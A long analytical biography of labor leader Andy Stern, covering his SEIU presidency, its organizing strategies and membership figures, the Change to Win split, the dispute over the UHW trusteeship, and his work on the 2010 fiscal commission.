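# Andy Stern: from president of the SEIU to advocate of a universal basic income

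## From welfare caseworker to union president, 1973–2004

Andy Stern is an American labor leader who headed the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), a union of janitors, home care workers, nurses, security guards and public employees, from 1996 to 2010. In 2016 he published a book arguing for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. The argument drew notice because Stern had spent nearly four decades raising incomes the way unions do, by bargaining over jobs, and had concluded that there would be too few good jobs left for this.

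### Locals, national unions and density

An American union member belongs to a local, a branch with its own officers that covers a workplace, an area or an industry. Locals make up a national union such as the SEIU, which takes a share of their dues and can in some circumstances remove their officers. Most national unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation that supports its member unions but cannot command them. The federation had 58 member unions, according to *The New Boss*, a New York Times Magazine profile of Stern (Bai, 2005). Power had traditionally sat near the bottom of this structure, and Stern spent much of his career trying to move it upward.

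Union density is the share of workers in an industry or a country who belong to a union. Mayer's *Union Membership Trends in the United States* (2004) puts the national peak at 28.3% of employed workers in 1954 and the 2003 level at 11.5%. The often-repeated figure of a third for the 1950s excludes the self-employed. The government's annual survey, which covers only wage and salary workers, has comparable figures from 1983, when density was 20.1%. In 1995, the last full year before Stern became president, density was 14.9% overall, 37.8% in government and 10.4% in private industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members in 1995* (1996). By 2025 the overall figure was 10.0%, according to the bureau's *Union Members — 2025* (2026).

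### From Philadelphia to Washington

Stern graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1971. According to the Capital Research Center, a group critical of unions, he became a caseworker for the state welfare department in 1973. The SEIU had recently organized the caseworkers, so the job made him a member of its Local 668. By Stern's own account, retold in Samuel Hughes's profile of him for the university's alumni magazine, he went to a lunchtime union meeting partly for the free pizza. A staff representative there nominated him for assistant shop steward, a deputy workplace representative, and declared him elected in under ten seconds.

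He soon fell out with the union's leaders. According to *Labor's Love Lost*, a 2008 profile in The New Republic, Stern became convinced that the union's lawyer had sold the caseworkers out, because the lawyer had settled the last details of their contract beside a swimming pool at a fundraiser for the lieutenant governor. Stern helped lead a strike that the union had not authorized. He later recalled suspecting that the union's structure gave its staff too much authority and its members too little. His opponents inside the SEIU would make a similar complaint about him thirty years later. At one point the union suspended him and the other Philadelphia officers, accusing them of financial improprieties and of promoting a break with the SEIU. More than a hundred members went with him to the hearing in Harrisburg, Hughes writes, and the SEIU's president reinstated all the officers. The following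 year Stern won the presidency of the local. The New Republic dates this to 1978, other biographies to 1977.

Soon afterwards he tried to organize a nursing home in Harrisburg. To win recognition through an election, a union collects signed cards from workers who want it and asks the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that supervises union elections, to hold a vote. Stern had cards from most of the workers. But an employer can campaign between the filing and the vote, and this one threatened workers in one-on-one meetings and changed the shifts of union sympathizers. The union lost by a wide margin. Much the same was happening across the country, and most AFL-CIO unions decided that organizing in such a climate was hopeless. Stern's later methods suggest that he drew a different lesson, that a union has to overcome the employer's resistance before it asks workers to take the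 risk of supporting it.

John Sweeney, who became president of the SEIU in 1980, was hiring young college graduates to look for a way around the problem. In 1984 he made Stern his national organizing director.

### The 1996 election

Sweeney won the presidency of the AFL-CIO in October 1995, after Stern helped run his campaign. Richard Cordtz, Sweeney's 74-year-old second in command, took over the SEIU in December. In Hughes's account, which comes from Bai, Cordtz "wasted no time" in firing Stern and having him escorted from the building. Stern vowed not to return to headquarters unless he was moving into the president's office, and six weeks later his allies in the locals helped elect him. The New Republic adds that yellow police tape sealed Stern's office after he was fired.

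Cordtz had said at once that he would run for a full term. Stern announced his own candidacy on February 27, 1996, before Cordtz fired him for insubordination on March 1. Cordtz lost Sweeney's support by choosing Gus Bevona as his running mate. Bevona headed the New York building workers' Local 32BJ, earned some $400,000 a year and had reportedly used union money to build himself a penthouse. By March 11, locals with nearly two-thirds of the membership backed Stern, and Cordtz withdrew and endorsed him that day. In April the convention elected Stern, who at 45 became the youngest president in the union's history.

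Stern had helped organize many of the locals that backed him. Sal Rosselli, who led a health care local in the San Francisco Bay Area and later became Stern's chief opponent within the union, also supported him, according to In These Times' *Dissent in the Ranks*.

### Organizing a whole market

Stern's central idea about organizing came from a complaint by unionized cleaning contractors, who told the SEIU that they were losing accounts to nonunion competitors. The owner of an office building typically hires a contractor to clean it, and contractors compete for the job largely on price. Suppose that wages make up four-fifths of a contractor's costs. If the contractor signs with the union and raises pay by 25%, it has to raise its price by 20% to keep the same profit margin. The owner can then give the work to a lower bidder, in which case the janitors lose their jobs and the union loses members.

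According to Hughes, Stern concluded from this that if a raise at one firm would ruin it, the union should organize "all their competitors" instead of taking on firms one at a time. Once every contractor in a city pays the same rate, none can underbid the others by cutting wages, so they have to compete on efficiency and quality. The owner pays more for cleaning but has no cheaper bidder to turn to. On this view, a union's strength depends on the share of workers it represents in each local market, and a union with many members scattered over many markets can be weak in all of them. In an interview with The New Republic, Stern cited the car industry as a warning. The United Auto Workers had a strong presence at Ford, General Motors and Chrysler but suffered badly once Toyota and Honda opened nonunion plants in the South.

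The first contractor to raise wages would be underbid by the others, so in northern New Jersey the SEIU wrote janitors' contracts that took effect only after a majority of employers in the area had signed. In a market of eleven contractors, for example, the first five to sign would keep paying the old wage until a sixth signed. All six contracts would then begin together, and each firm would face five cheaper rivals instead of the ten it would have faced by raising wages alone. The five nonunion firms could still underbid, and the firms that had signed might not have a majority of the work, so the union had to keep organizing after the contracts began.

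The New Republic reports that by 2008 the SEIU represented 70% of northern New Jersey's janitors and that their pay had risen considerably. The magazine credits the scheme but gives no wage figures or comparison with another city, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the clause and how much from ordinary pressure on employers. Cleaning is also a favorable case for the theory, because employers cannot escape a high local wage by moving the work abroad.

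The clause could reassure an employer who was willing to talk. Most were not, and Stern admitted that finding any who would meet the union even partway was "nearly impossible." For the rest, the SEIU used Justice for Janitors, a campaign it had begun in the mid-1980s. The union and allied community groups pressed building owners and cleaning contractors not to resist when janitors tried to organize. When gentle pressure failed, organizers blocked traffic, stormed private meetings and filed shareholder resolutions. Targeting owners made sense because they chose and paid the contractors. The union used similar tactics elsewhere. In a campaign against one health care company, organizers told employees to report as many safety problems as they could find, so that inspections would bog the company down. The New Republic puts the number of janitors organized through Justice for Janitors since 1985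 at 225,000.

Stern ran the department behind the campaign for its first decade, but Stephen Lerner is usually credited with designing it. Lerner had started out on the United Farm Workers' grape and lettuce boycotts and joined the SEIU's staff in 1986. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Penn, told Hughes that the campaign's attempt to take the moral high ground as well as apply pressure was a throwback to the farm workers, but more sophisticated.

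A well-known example of the results is the New York janitor in CBS News' *Andy Stern*, a 60 Minutes profile, who had made $53,000 in a year, with overtime. But New York was Bevona's old territory, and his local had kept pay high for a shrinking membership while doing little to recruit new members. The janitor's pay is decent evidence that a strong union raises janitors' wages, but poor evidence that Stern's organizing did.

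### The Los Angeles home care vote

The SEIU won its largest single victory in a different way, by organizing home care workers, who bathe, cook for and otherwise look after elderly and disabled people in their clients' homes. Delp and Quan (2002), in *Homecare Worker Organizing in California*, reconstructed the campaign from union files and more than 20 interviews. The Los Angeles local recruited easily, signing up 12,000 workers in less than six months in 1987–88, when they earned $3.72 an hour. But the workers had nobody to bargain with. The state program that issued their paychecks had no authority to negotiate, and the clients who hired and fired them did not pay them. The SEIU sued Los Angeles County for failing to bargain, but the judge did not rule that the county, or any other level of government, had to do so.

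So the union sought a law that would create an employer. It proposed a "public authority," a county body that would act as the workers' employer in bargaining and run a registry to match workers with clients. Disabled people's organizations had to agree, since they had won the home care program. Many of their members feared strikes and losing control over who came into their homes. The SEIU sided with them against a rival plan to route the money through private agencies. In Alameda County, where the question of firing became pressing, the union contract left clients free to dismiss a worker with or without cause.

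State laws passed in 1992 and 1993 set out how public authorities would work, and the fight then moved to the counties. The Los Angeles supervisors resisted creating an authority because they expected wage demands. Home care workers picketed their offices and filed mass applications for jobs as zookeepers, arguing that people who cared for animals earned more. The supervisors passed an ordinance establishing the authority in 1997.

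In the February 1999 vote, state officials mailed slightly more than 74,000 ballots and got about 20,000 back, with 16,250 votes for the union and 1,925 against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Home-Care Workers' Vote for Union a Landmark for Labor* (1999). The union won 89% of the valid votes on a turnout of 27%. About 22% of the workforce voted yes, so accounts of 74,000 workers voting to join the SEIU oversimplify the result. The win let the union represent all 74,000, but it still had to sign them up as members. Low turnout is not surprising in a workforce scattered across a huge county, where by one estimate 40% left the job each year. Delp and Quan still rank the vote as the biggest organizing victory in the United States since Ford's River Rouge workers joined the auto workers' union in 1941.

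Neither the county nor the new authority opposed the drive, in sharp contrast to the Harrisburg nursing home. But the theory of leveling a market does not explain what the workers could then win, because public budgets set home care wages and there were no competing bidders to bring up to a common rate. San Francisco's government agreed to pay for raises, and by the time Delp and Quan wrote, its home care workers had $9.70 an hour with medical and dental benefits. In Los Angeles, where workers had been on the state minimum of $5.75 at the time of the vote, the ordinance ruled out any net cost to the county unless somebody found new revenue. Both workforces had a union, and the difference in money came largely from local politics, which gave the SEIU a strong reason to build political power as well as membership. In Illinois, the union recruited and lobbied for ten years before the state agreed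 to a contract for 49,000 home-based child care providers, with a raise of 35% over three years, CBS News reported.

The Los Angeles campaign began when Stern was organizing director and ended in his third year as president. The people who ran it there included Ophelia McFadden and David Rolf of the SEIU and home care workers such as Verdia Daniels, who became president of the new local.

### Money and structure

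As president, Stern put more of the national union's money into organizing. In 1995 the AFL-CIO had begun urging its member unions to spend at least 30% of their budgets on organizing, and InfluenceWatch, a website critical of unions, estimates that the SEIU was already at about that level under Sweeney. Biographies of Stern usually put the share under him at nearly half, a round number that is probably a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The SEIU reported spending $144.7 million in 2000, according to a Labor Department filing reproduced in the labordata database, and half of that would be around $72 million a year. Stern later told In These Times, in *The New Face of SEIU*, that the union had decided in 1996 to be "a union that won for its members and not just tried."

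He also reorganized the SEIU's locals, which were too fragmented to confront a whole industry at once and sometimes refused to cooperate or even crossed each other's picket lines. The union's 2000 convention adopted a policy that, according to SEIU (2009), led to a clear trend toward consolidation by industry and area. Mary Kay Henry, then an executive vice president, said in the Los Angeles Times' *SEIU merger to create healthcare 'mega-local' in California* that since 1996 the union had been moving people who did the same job into one local per state. In California it regrouped 600,000 workers into a few very large locals, some with more than 100,000 members.

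When local leaders stood in his way, Stern often used trusteeship, in which the national union takes control of a local and removes its elected officers. Unions generally reserve this for corruption or financial misconduct. The writer Vanessa Tait counted about 40 trusteeships between 1996 and 2005, covering about 14% of the SEIU's affiliates, according to the left-wing magazine Left Turn. Some of the deposed officers were hard to defend, including one who was removed after driving a union car drunk and without a license. The same centralization contributed to the dispute over mergers and employer deals that later split the union.

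### How far the union grew

Everyone agrees that the SEIU grew quickly, but it is harder to establish how quickly and by what means. The Reuther Library's *SEIU Organizing Department Records*, a guide to the union's archive, describes growth of 500,000 members that brought the total to a million by 1992. SEIU (2008) claimed that the union had added more than a million members since 1996, for a total of nearly 2 million.

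| Year | Members | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | under 600,000 | Hughes |
| 1992 | 1 million | Reuther Library |
| 1996 | about 1.1 million | InfluenceWatch |
| 2000 | 1,374,300 | Labor Department filing, via labordata |
| 2004 | 1.8 million | Bai |
| 2008 | nearly 2 million | SEIU |
| 2010 | 2.2 million | round figure in press reports of Stern's retirement |

Only the number for 2000 comes from an official filing. The others are round figures, and Hughes notes that the 1.8 million included retirees. The 2010 total looks high if it counts only members, since the union's 2014 filing listed about 1.8 million regular members and, separately, some 180,000 nonmembers who paid fees. The claim of a million new members is also hard to reconcile with the totals, because adding more than a million to the initial 1.1 million would have taken the union past 2 million, not just close to it. *SEIU's Civil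 War*, a critical account published by In These Times, puts the growth over Stern's first 13 years at about 50%, which would mean a total nearer 1.65 million.

Part of the increase came from mergers with other unions, which don't add to the number of Americans in unions. In 1998 the 130,000 members of Local 1199, a New York health care union, voted to affiliate, according to SEIU's *Winning a Voice for Healthcare Workers*. That is nearly half of the rise of roughly 274,000 between 1996 and 2000. The Los Angeles home care workers would account for about another quarter, if all of them joined. The Los Angeles Business Journal attributed only 6% of total membership to mergers, but 6% of 1.8 million is 108,000, fewer than Local 1199 alone brought in. Growth under Sweeney also came from both affiliations and organizing, according to the archive guide.

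The SEIU was still organizing many new workers, counting 114,158 who voted to join in 2007 alone, although the Los Angeles result suggests that such totals may count everyone covered by the votes rather than the votes themselves. Even so, the share of US workers in unions fell from 14.9% in 1995 to 12.1% when The New Republic profiled Stern in 2008. In November 2004, he had already told the AFL-CIO to merge its 58 unions into 20 and threatened to take the SEIU out if it refused.

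## The break with the AFL-CIO and the dispute inside the SEIU, 2005–2010

Stern put his demands in a letter to the AFL-CIO's executive council on November 9, 2004, a week after George W. Bush won re-election although unions had spent more than $150 million to defeat him. Greenhouse (2004) reports in *Largest Union Issues Call for Major Changes* that Stern wanted the member unions to merge until perhaps fewer than 20 remained. The federation would return half of the dues it collected, as part of a plan to free $2 billion for organizing over five years. It would also spend the $25 million a year it received in royalties from a union credit card on a campaign to organize Wal-Mart. Finally, it would gain the power to stop a union from signing a contract that undercut what other unions had won in the same industry.

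Stern's reasoning extended his idea that a union has to organize a whole market. The Nation's *Can't Workers of the World Unite?*, an early 2005 report on the debate, gives the figures. Forty of the federation's unions had fewer than 100,000 members, which Stern thought too few to pay for serious organizing. At least four significant unions represented workers in 13 of 15 major sectors, and transportation had as many as 15 unions. When the SEIU tried to organize security guards in Los Angeles in 2004, locals of the Teamsters and other unions offered employers deals to keep it out. Employers that can choose their union tend to choose the cheapest, so competition between unions can lower wages, much as competition between cleaning contractors does. Stern proposed putting three lead unions in charge of each sector.

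Stern also wanted the AFL-CIO to have the power to order mergers. "Voluntarism doesn't work," he told The Nation, citing failed joint organizing projects in Houston and Las Vegas. But even his closest allies did not want to give the federation that power, and he had to drop the idea. There were also doubts about whether mergers would help. Several studies had found that they rarely lead to growth, and the old AFL and CIO had organized faster while they were competing with each other. Stern's categories also changed. He began with industries and later added occupations, and the recent merger of his allies UNITE, a garment workers' union, and HERE, a hotel workers' union, did not follow his guidelines.

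### Sweeney's case and the charges against Stern

Sweeney, who had brought Stern to Washington and was now the main target of his criticism, replied that he welcomed many of the proposals and was already carrying some of them out. By early 2005 about 25 of the AFL-CIO's 58 unions were indeed spending between 10% and 50% of their budgets on organizing, compared with an estimated average of 3% in the early 1990s. But Richard Hurd of Cornell University told The Nation that AFL-CIO unions had gone on losing ground at nearly the same rate as under Sweeney's predecessor. Sweeney had not stopped the decline, and neither had more money for organizing, Stern's main remedy, which the unions had already tried to a considerable extent.

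They disagreed more sharply about what had to come first. Sweeney's side argued that the law allowed employers to defeat organizing drives, so unions needed friendlier governments before they could grow much. The AFL-CIO was campaigning for a law that would grant recognition to any union that signed up a majority of workers at a workplace. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Consensus lacking among plans to revamp AFL-CIO*, Sweeney's plan would have mobilized members around political issues all year and put full-time political directors in key states. Stern's dues rebate would have left less money for this. James Hoffa, the Teamsters' president, had himself said that a rebate would cut the federation's budget in half.

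Among the dissidents, Joe Hansen, president of the United Food and Commercial Workers, blamed the hostile political climate on the failure to organize, not the reverse. But the SEIU's own history counts against that view, since the Los Angeles home care vote would have been useless without state laws and a county ordinance. Hughes notes that the SEIU was also the largest contributor in 2004 to both the Democratic and the Republican governors' associations. InfluenceWatch points out that the breakaway unions complained about the AFL-CIO's political spending while concentrating heavily on politics themselves. I think this charge of inconsistency fits the coalition better than it fits Stern, whose ten-point plan had called for more political work as well as more organizing.

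Tom Buffenbarger, president of the Machinists' union, also attacked Stern personally, comparing him to Vladimir Putin in Bai's profile and elsewhere calling him "a rather small peacock." Edward McElroy, who led the American Federation of Teachers, considered the proposals antidemocratic, according to BusinessWeek's *We Have to Take A Different Look*. Stern answered in the Los Angeles Times' *Head of Big Service-Workers Union Weighs Separation From AFL-CIO* that the two sides had a "philosophical difference" over how to grow stronger, which no deal over money or jobs could settle. According to The New Republic, clashing egos probably mattered as much as ideas.

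Stern did not have enough votes in any case. The unions on his side held about 40%, and in June 2005 the executive council backed Sweeney's plans over the opposition of five unions, the Associated Press reported.

### Seven unions leave

The SEIU and the Teamsters left the AFL-CIO on July 25, 2005, at the start of its convention in Chicago. Sweeney called it a "grievous insult" to working people, NPR reported. The seven unions that formed Change to Win left over five years, though later accounts often have them walking out together. The Carpenters had left on March 29, 2001, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Carpenters break with AFL-CIO and building trades* (2001). The United Food and Commercial Workers left on July 29, 2005, and the board of UNITE HERE voted to leave on September 13, as UNITE HERE (2005) announced the next day. The seven founded Change to Win two weeks later, while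 the United Farm Workers and the Laborers were still in the AFL-CIO. The Farm Workers left in January 2006 and the Laborers on June 1, according to the Associated Press' *Laborers Union Exits AFL-CIO* (2006).

The first three departures of 2005 cost the AFL-CIO $28 million of an estimated $120 million budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3rd Union Decides to Abandon AFL-CIO*. In all, its membership fell from a little over 13 million to a little over 9 million, according to The American Prospect (2025).

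### Whether the split produced more organizing

*Estimating the Effect of “Change to Win” on Union Organizing* (Aleks 2015) is the best test of how the split affected organizing. Rachel Aleks, then at Cornell, used ten years of records from the National Labor Relations Board and the National Mediation Board, which runs union elections at airlines and railroads. She examined whether unions won their elections and the number and percentage of workers they organized.

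Aleks used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in the breakaway unions' results after 2005 with the change in the AFL-CIO unions' results. Looking only at the breakaway unions would be misleading, because a change in the economy or in the labor board could have affected every union. For example, if the Change to Win unions had won 60% of their elections before the split and 66% afterwards, while AFL-CIO unions went from 55% to 61%, both groups would have gained six points and the estimated effect of the split would be zero. The method assumes that both groups' results would have changed by the same amount if the split had never happened.

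Aleks found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of her measures, though this does not rule out a small gain. Comparing the groups also would not reveal a benefit they shared, for example if competition from Change to Win pushed AFL-CIO unions to organize harder.

Election records have a larger gap, which matters especially for the SEIU. They omit workers whose employers recognized a union without an election, as well as home care and child care workers who organized under state law. Fraser (2010), in *the SEIU Andy Stern leaves behind*, attributes close to half of the union's organizing growth between 1996 and 2006 to political campaigns for such workers. This suggests that the union had found a good way to grow, but because most of that growth came while the SEIU was still in the AFL-CIO, it is rather weak evidence that the union needed a new federation.

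The SEIU's results in private industry were modest by Stern's own standard, density. Fraser reports that in 2008 the union represented less than 10% of the country's hospital workers, just under 11% of nursing home employees and less than 8% of property services workers. It had strongholds, such as the janitors of northern New Jersey, but was far from organizing a whole national market.

### The end of Change to Win

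Stern contributed to the breakup of Change to Win, which began in 2009. As the merger of UNITE and HERE was failing, he invited the whole union to join the SEIU. When it did not join, he encouraged the UNITE side to break away and join as Workers United. He argued that the SEIU should represent workers at hotels whose owners also employed SEIU janitors and guards. John Wilhelm, the president of UNITE HERE and once an ally, called the SEIU "an acquisition machine." Wilhelm was a party to the dispute, but Sweeney also called Stern's conduct "despicable," according to Fraser.

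The Carpenters left Change to Win that summer, and what remained of UNITE HERE rejoined the AFL-CIO in September. The Laborers returned on October 1, 2010, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Laborers' Union Rejoins AFL-CIO* (2010), and the United Food and Commercial Workers followed in 2013. Change to Win later renamed itself the Strategic Organizing Center, and the Teamsters left it in 2022.

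On January 8, 2025, the boards of the SEIU and the AFL-CIO voted unanimously to reunite, according to *Service workers SEIU union rejoins AFL-CIO after 20 years* (Boak, 2025). Union leaders said they could better share research and organizing methods together, which is close to what Stern had wanted from a separate federation. The SEIU planned to keep working with the Strategic Organizing Center, but its return to the AFL-CIO ended the center's role as a rival federation.

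Stern supported the SEIU's return to the AFL-CIO. In a post on X quoted in Brady's *SEIU Rejoins AFL-CIO After 20 Years Apart* (2025), he said it was "an appropriate time" to unite and called Change to Win "a worthy experiment at a moment in history." The Capital Research Center's *The SEIU and the Teamsters Changed to Lose* (2025) concludes more bluntly that the breakaway unions failed to reverse labor's decline. The Center is hostile to unions, but Aleks's results and the continued fall in union density support its conclusion.

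### The nursing-home agreements

While Stern was trying to change the labor movement, a dispute was growing inside the SEIU over what the union should give employers in exchange for new members. The dispute arose from organizing-rights agreements, in which an employer stops resisting a union drive in return for something from the union. Stern had turned to these agreements after a long, unsuccessful fight with Beverly Enterprises, a large nursing home chain. In 2003 he proposed that the SEIU lobby state legislatures for more nursing home funding in exchange for organizing rights at Beverly. Both sides had an interest in more funding because public money pays for much nursing home care.

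The New Republic reports that the SEIU secretly made a similar deal that year with a group of California chains. The homes agreed to stop resisting organizing, and the union agreed to seek more state money for them and to back a measure limiting patients' right to sue over neglect or abuse. The union abandoned the measure after a public outcry. In Washington State, the SEIU promised to lobby for millions of dollars in Medicaid payments in exchange for organizing rights. That agreement ran for ten years, barred workers from striking or speaking out publicly, and gave employers the final say over which homes the union could organize.

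Sal Rosselli had supported the California deal at first. His local, United Healthcare Workers-West (UHW), had 150,000 members and was among the fastest-growing in the SEIU. By 2006 he had turned against the agreements. They severely limited workers' ability to expose unsafe conditions, although the union had once told health care workers to report every safety problem they could find. The employers now also wanted the sole right to set pay, dismiss workers, eliminate jobs and outsource. In an internal memo, UHW complained that workers were saying "the boss brought us the union." After SF Weekly obtained the memo in 2007, the SEIU put the agreements on hold.

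Much of the evidence about the dispute comes from participants, with Rosselli and UHW's staff on one side and Stern and the SEIU's officials on the other. The New Republic interviewed both Rosselli and Stern. Fraser's article in The Nation is strongly critical of Stern, and the rival union that Rosselli later founded reposted it on its website.

In a February 2008 resignation letter, Rosselli accused the SEIU of pursuing "growth at any cost" and of trading away members' rights without asking them. UHW had arranged for about 200 contracts covering 100,000 workers to expire in the same year, which would have given it great leverage. Rosselli accused Stern of sending in national representatives to seek softer terms.

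Stern replied, as he had to other critics, that density had to come first, and that unions had to make decisions at a state or national level because companies did. He and his colleagues said that a national committee of elected local leaders set bargaining tactics, and that Rosselli simply disliked being outvoted. "Everybody would like democracy to work so that they're in charge," Stern told The New Republic. He had been franker in 2005, when he told The Nation that he thought Americans joined unions to gain the strength to change their lives, not for democracy.

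Kate Bronfenbrenner, a Cornell researcher who had studied such deals extensively and belonged to neither camp, thought the important question was what a union gave up to get them. She told Fraser that some of the SEIU's agreements had worked very well because they combined pressure from the top with organizing among the workers, but that in recent years the union had backed away from the organizing. Her distinction seems right. Employer neutrality removes the obstacle that had defeated Stern in Harrisburg, but a deal that also bans strikes and public criticism for ten years takes away much of what the new members could use their union for. Higher density does not obviously make up for that.

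### The trusteeship over United Healthcare Workers-West

By early 2008 the two sides were in open conflict. Stern moved to dissolve the California council that Rosselli headed, and in March he wrote to Rosselli about "financial irregularities" and "unethical conduct." UHW officials said Stern was preparing to take over the local. Rosselli planned to ask the union's June convention to let members elect the SEIU's president directly, instead of through delegates.

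The SEIU also wanted to move about 65,000 of UHW's nursing home and home care workers into a separate statewide local. It appointed Ray Marshall, a former US labor secretary, to hold hearings on a trusteeship. In January 2009 Marshall recommended one only if UHW refused the transfer. UHW did not accept the transfer on the SEIU's terms, and on January 27 the SEIU removed UHW's officers and took control of the local. Rosselli and other deposed leaders then founded the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW).

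The SEIU sued them, and in April 2010 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded it about $1.5 million in damages against NUHW and a number of its leaders for using UHW's resources to resist the national union. The verdict concerned the officers' duties to their union, not whether the nursing-home agreements had been good for workers.

By June 2010, Fraser reports, nearly 4,300 members in 11 bargaining units had voted to leave the SEIU for NUHW, a small fraction of UHW's membership. The SEIU won the largest vote, held that autumn at the hospital company Kaiser Permanente, where it had nearly 50,000 members. But the fights with NUHW and UNITE HERE had cost the SEIU millions of dollars, and by the end of 2009 it was spending less per member on representation than at any time since 2002.

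### Influence in Washington

Stern's standing in Washington peaked while his position in the labor movement was deteriorating. He put the SEIU's spending to elect Barack Obama in 2008 at $60.7 million, and Fraser describes him as one of the new president's closest confidants outside government. When the White House released its first large set of visitor records in October 2009, Stern's name appeared more often than anyone else's. The SEIU campaigned hard for the health care law that Obama signed in March 2010, which benefited millions of workers outside unions. Stern had earlier been willing to work even with Wal-Mart on health care reform. By Fraser's account, he also put more time and energy than anyone into the Employee Free Choice Act, which would have made it easier for workers to unionize by letting them form a union by signing cards, but the bill failed in the same Congress. Stern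 left office in the spring of 2010.

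## The fiscal commission, Columbia and the turn to basic income, 2010–2015

Stern has explained his departure from the SEIU in two ways. On April 14, 2010, he told members that there was "a time to learn, a time to lead, and a time to leave." In the union's announcement, SEIU (2010), he described the passage of health care reform as the right moment for new leaders to renew the union. He did not mention technology or any doubt about where the economy was going.

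Six years later he gave a different reason. In *Moving towards a universal basic income*, an extract from his book published on a World Bank blog, Stern writes that after nearly fifteen years as president he had lost his "ability to predict labor's future." He says he had managed it for his first decade or so in office, but that the economy was fragmenting too fast by 2010. In July 2016 he said on The Diane Rehm Show, a public radio program, that he had "lost the ideas" he needed to lead a big organization.

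Stern did not make up the later explanation after the fact, though it suits a man promoting a book about the future of work. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that April, quoted in an article that China Labour Bulletin (2010) reposted, he asked whether unions were ready for workers who would have "seven or 12 jobs by the time they're 35." In August he told a Georgetown student newspaper that unions were "better historians than futurists" and needed a new model (Stangler, 2010, *On the record with new senior research fellow Andy Stern*). He was already unsure about labor's future, but he blamed global wage competition and unions' failure to adapt, not automation, and he talked as if unions could still catch up.

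### What others said about the resignation

Stern's friends told Greenhouse (2010) that he was leaving voluntarily, to make way for younger leaders and have more time for his personal life. They noted that he had often called for term limits or mandatory retirement for union leaders. Stern said that he had seen too many labor leaders "stay way too long," in a Washington Post interview quoted in Uprising Radio's *SEIU Leadership Rejects Stern's Hand-Picked Successor* (2010). Still, HealthLeaders Media noted that he left two years before his term ended. His spokeswoman said he "hasn't figured out what he wants to do next," according to Workday Magazine's *SEIU President Andy Stern to resign*.

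Other observers pointed to the union's troubles, including the trusteeship in California and the fight with UNITE HERE. MacGillis's *At the peak of his influence, SEIU chief set to leave mixed legacy* reported that the SEIU had added 300,000 workers from 2006 to 2009 but only 50,000 in the latest year. It owed $121 million, and its $188 million in assets included IOUs from locals that were short of money. Stern had told members that he was leaving the union "on solid ground financially." *Departing SEIU Chief Stern Grew, Split Big Labor* (2010), an NPR report carried by KPBS, quoted Steve Early, a former organizer for the communications workers' union and a longtime critic, as saying that the SEIU's model of growth had begun to unravel "like a Ponzi scheme."

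According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Wall Street Journal described Stern as leaving "amid turmoil," while the columnist Harold Meyerson described him as leaving "at the height of his power." Both descriptions were accurate, but neither is evidence that the turmoil drove him out. Bob Bruno, a labor relations professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago, doubted that Stern felt pressure to step down for the movement's good.

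Stern backed Anna Burger, his second in command, to succeed him, but according to Littler, an employment law firm, she withdrew because she lacked the votes of the union's executive vice presidents. The board chose Mary Kay Henry, who promised to repair relations with other unions. The leadership evidently wanted some change, but Henry belonged to Stern's inner circle and, as Fraser notes, had approved his more controversial decisions, so her election was hardly a revolt against him.

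### The fiscal commission

After leaving the union, Stern kept one public role, his seat on the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform. Obama had appointed the commission on February 18, 2010, after failing to win enough support in Congress for a formal one. Its co-chairs were Erskine Bowles, a former chief of staff to President Clinton, and Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator. The commission had to find a way to balance the budget by 2015, excluding interest payments on the national debt.

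The commission had 18 members, most of them sitting members of Congress. A plan needed 14 votes, so neither party's appointees could pass one alone. According to The Nation's *Don't Let Deficit Panel Co-Chairs Hype a Bad Plan*, the Democratic leaders of the House and Senate had promised to hold votes on any plan that got them.

Bowles and Simpson proposed to reduce deficits by $3.9 trillion over ten years, with $2 in spending cuts for every $1 in new taxes, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Plan Draws Diverse Support*. Much of the new revenue would have come from reducing tax expenditures (deductions, exemptions and credits), such as the mortgage interest deduction. The plan would also have cut Social Security benefits, raised the gas tax by 15 cents and cut more than $400 billion from Medicare, as PBS NewsHour's *Debt Commission Fails to Send Plan to Congress* (2010) reported.

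On December 3, 2010, the commission voted 11–7 in favor of the plan, three votes short of the 14 needed. Stern voted against it, but he could not have saved it by changing his vote. Three House Republicans also voted no because they objected to the tax increases or wanted deeper cuts in benefit programs, while two House Democrats thought that the plan would burden poor and middle-class people too heavily. The other opponent was Senator Max Baucus.

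He gave his reason in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, saying that the country had "a fiscal deficit and an investment deficit" and that the plan dealt only with the first. By an investment deficit he meant too little government spending on things that would make the economy grow, such as infrastructure and education. He also said that the plan deserved a vote, which is odd because it needed 14 votes on the commission to secure one in Congress. Richard Durbin, a liberal Democratic senator who also disliked much of the plan, voted yes to remain part of the debate.

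### Stern's own plan

A day or two before the vote, Stern released an alternative, the 21st Century Plan for America's Leadership. It would have produced about $4 trillion in savings and revenue by 2020, according to *Stern Releases Plan to Lower the Budget Deficit...and the "Investment Deficit"*, a post by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. Most of this would have come from cuts to discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress approves each year, and about $1 trillion from changes to tax expenditures and the income tax. The plan was surprisingly conventional for someone who had led a union of public employees until that spring.

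The unconventional part of the plan was a permanent Invest in America fund, which would start in 2015 with $75 billion and grow by 3% a year. An outside panel would recommend how to spend the money on infrastructure, the electricity grid, education and broadband. The fund would spend about $87 billion in 2020 and about $485 billion in all from 2015 to 2020, roughly an eighth of the plan's $4 trillion. If prices rose by 2% a year, the fund's real value would grow by only about 1% a year.

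To pay for it, Stern proposed a tax on internet gambling and a fee on short-term stock trades, according to both CRFB and The Fiscal Times' *Yet Another Deficit Reduction Plan*. CRFB also lists better collection of taxes already owed, and The Fiscal Times lists a new top tax rate on income above $1 million. Stern also raised the idea of a value-added tax, a tax on consumption common in Europe. He returned to several of these ideas in 2016, when he had to explain how the country could afford a basic income.

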